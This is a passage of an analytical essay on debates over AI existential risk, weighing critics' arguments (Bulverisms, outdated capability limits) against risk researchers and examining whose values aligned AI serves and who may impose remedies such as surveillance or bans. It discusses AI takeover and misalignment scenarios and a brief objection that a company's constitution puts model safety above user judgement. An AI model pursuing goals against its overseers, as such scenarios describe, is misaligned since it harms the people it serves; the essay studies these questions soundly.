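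Other critics infer that a belief is false from where it came from or whom it benefits. The summary at the head of Ball's article describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". But the idea predates DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by years. In 1965 I. J. Good worried about keeping a superior machine docile, and in 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the existential risks. Even if the industry had invented the idea, the idea could still be true.

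The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that technology executives imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they see their own companies in it. Scott Alexander parodied this reasoning in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that one could "debunk" black holes in the same way, since star physicists draw money away from the humanities and so naturally imagine stars that swallow everything nearby. Such resemblances are easy to find, even for things that exist. But the parody works because astronomers have other evidence for black holes. In 2018 there was much less evidence about how advanced AI would behave, so Chiang's question about why people believed in the danger was more reasonable then than the parody makes it sound.

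Some sceptics find these arguments embarrassing. In The Deep Dish's *ai doom*, a former believer who now finds the fear silly complains that other sceptics mostly offer appeals to plausibility or "Bulverisms", such as the charge that technologists have reinvented religion. C. S. Lewis coined the word for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so foolish.

The remaining failure is relying on a limit that AI has already passed. In February 2023 Pinker pointed out that language models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander quotes the remark and notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that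 models can complete has grown exponentially.

A more recent argument became outdated even faster. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025), Mohamed El Louadi argued that nobody had observed what predictions of doom require, including AI that keeps improving itself. Less than a year later, METR found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. El Louadi could still make the narrower, safer claim that this isn't a runaway process, since people direct the research and the acceleration may not continue. Critics who rest their case on what AI can't yet do should also say what they would conclude if it could.

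### Hostile replies from the other side

Risk researchers and their allies should meet the same standard. Alexander told Pinker that his public writing on AI had been "dishonorable" and promised to impugn his honour after dealing with his arguments. Neither the insult nor the wealth of AI executives proves anything about AI. Alexander does at least separate the insult from the argument, so a reader can judge his reply about GPT-6 by itself. His charge that Pinker repeatedly expected progress to stall is also relevant, because a forecaster's record is evidence about the next forecast. The charge would count for more if Alexander compared Pinker's record with that of people who predicted imminent catastrophe.

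Alexander's other October essay, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), is less careful. He considers the suspicion that companies warn of extinction to promote their products, distract from present harms or get rid of competitors, and calls all of these stories "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

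This is good evidence that the industry didn't invent the fear and that many people who hold it are sincere. The survey also covers people well outside the small community that Ahmed studied, but its question combined extinction with disempowerment, so it can't show how many respondents expect extinction. Seymour and Becker, however, argue that even sincere warnings help the companies, and that claim can't be tested by surveying beliefs or tracing who voiced the fear first. Alexander refutes the conspiracy theory but doesn't answer this stronger objection, much as critics who refute the paperclip scenario leave stronger arguments for existential risk unanswered.

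### Who decides what counts as lost potential

Some of the critics' questions have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, and risk researchers have not answered them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk themselves, give the clearest account of these questions in *Democratising Risk*. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, longtermism and the view that we should maximise total well-being, and they argue that it shaped the field's main definitions and most of its popular books.

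One result is that a nuclear war that kills everyone belongs to the same category as a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this strange. They admit that an unpopular view might be correct, but they object to a small and unusual group defining humanity's interests on its own, particularly when it also advises governments.

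Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, tries not to specify what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp point out that this plan is circular, because people can't know that their potential is safe until they know what it consists of, and Ord postpones that question until after they are safe. He might reply that the first stage should keep as many options open as possible. But some options close others. For example, a world where humans can still become posthuman may be unable to remain a world of ordinary humans.

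Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how likely extinction is from the ethics of which futures are worth having. That would let people who disagree about posthumans work together on pandemics or AI. It would also force risk researchers to say which danger their numbers refer to. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century covers more than extinction, but journalists regularly report it as the chance that everyone dies. Researchers who seek public support on the grounds that nobody wants to die should report that chance separately.

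### Whose values an aligned system serves

Explanations of the alignment problem often use the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Swoboda and colleagues use it to show how hard it is to specify "what we actually want". But Midas was wishing only for himself, so an AI that understood him perfectly would have solved his problem without settling what his subjects wanted. In the same paper, Swoboda and colleagues describe the danger as goals "misaligned with human values" without specifying which humans they mean.

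The aims premise can avoid this question, because a system that nobody can direct is dangerous no matter who was supposed to direct it. The solution still has to answer it. An AI that faithfully served the United States government in the nineteenth century would have helped remove the Potawatomi from their land, and it would have been well aligned by the narrow technical standard, which requires only that a system do what its operators intend.

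Risk researchers know about this problem. Bostrom warned of a superintelligence that served a select group, and work on misuse and the concentration of power addresses part of the problem. Some would add that making AI controllable has to come first, since nobody's values will count if that fails. That may be the right order for research, but companies are already choosing the values of the models they sell. Robbins, writing in Rand's voice, objects that when an AI company's published constitution for its models ranks safety above everything else, the company puts safety above the user's judgement. Readers who reject Rand's politics can still ask who gave the company that authority.

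### Who may impose a drastic remedy

People may accept stronger measures against a greater danger. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that humans can recognise and manage the risk from AI, and suggest that "perhaps more drastic steps are needed". They mean putting significant resources into takeover scenarios, which is unnecessary according to the argument from human failings. Some proposed remedies would go much further by giving someone great power over everyone else. If human judgement is as poor as Swoboda and colleagues fear, the people who hold that power will judge poorly too.

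Cremer and Kemp call the danger that a response does more harm than good "response risk". Their main example is the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considered, which an authoritarian state could take over. A simple case with invented numbers shows how such a remedy might fail by the field's own accounting. Suppose AI brings a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Surveillance lowers it to 3%, but creates a separate 3% chance of a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. If the two dangers are independent, the total is

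1 − (0.97 × 0.97) ≈ 5.9%,

which is higher than before. The calculation depends entirely on the chance of tyranny, and people who distrust the authorities will estimate it very differently from people who expect to be the authorities.

Bans raise a similar problem. According to Robbins, Alexander thinks that either alignment research will succeed or humanity will need a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Such a ban is one of the strongest remedies for existential risk, and it might save everyone alive. But if it stopped humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, it would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. People who value ordinary human life would see no loss in that, while a transhumanist might see an enormous one. AI experts can estimate how much a ban would reduce the danger, but their expertise doesn't settle whose view should prevail.

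Cremer and Kemp want the public to have a say in such decisions, through surveys and organised deliberation as well as elections. This would be slow, and a majority can be wrong about a technical danger or indifferent to a minority, as American voters were to the Potawatomi. It would also be hard to do across borders, but a ban in only some countries might just move the work elsewhere. At present, though, the companies that build the systems and a few governments make most of the decisions about how fast to proceed. Risk researchers who think those decisions could end humanity have a particular reason to say who should make them instead.
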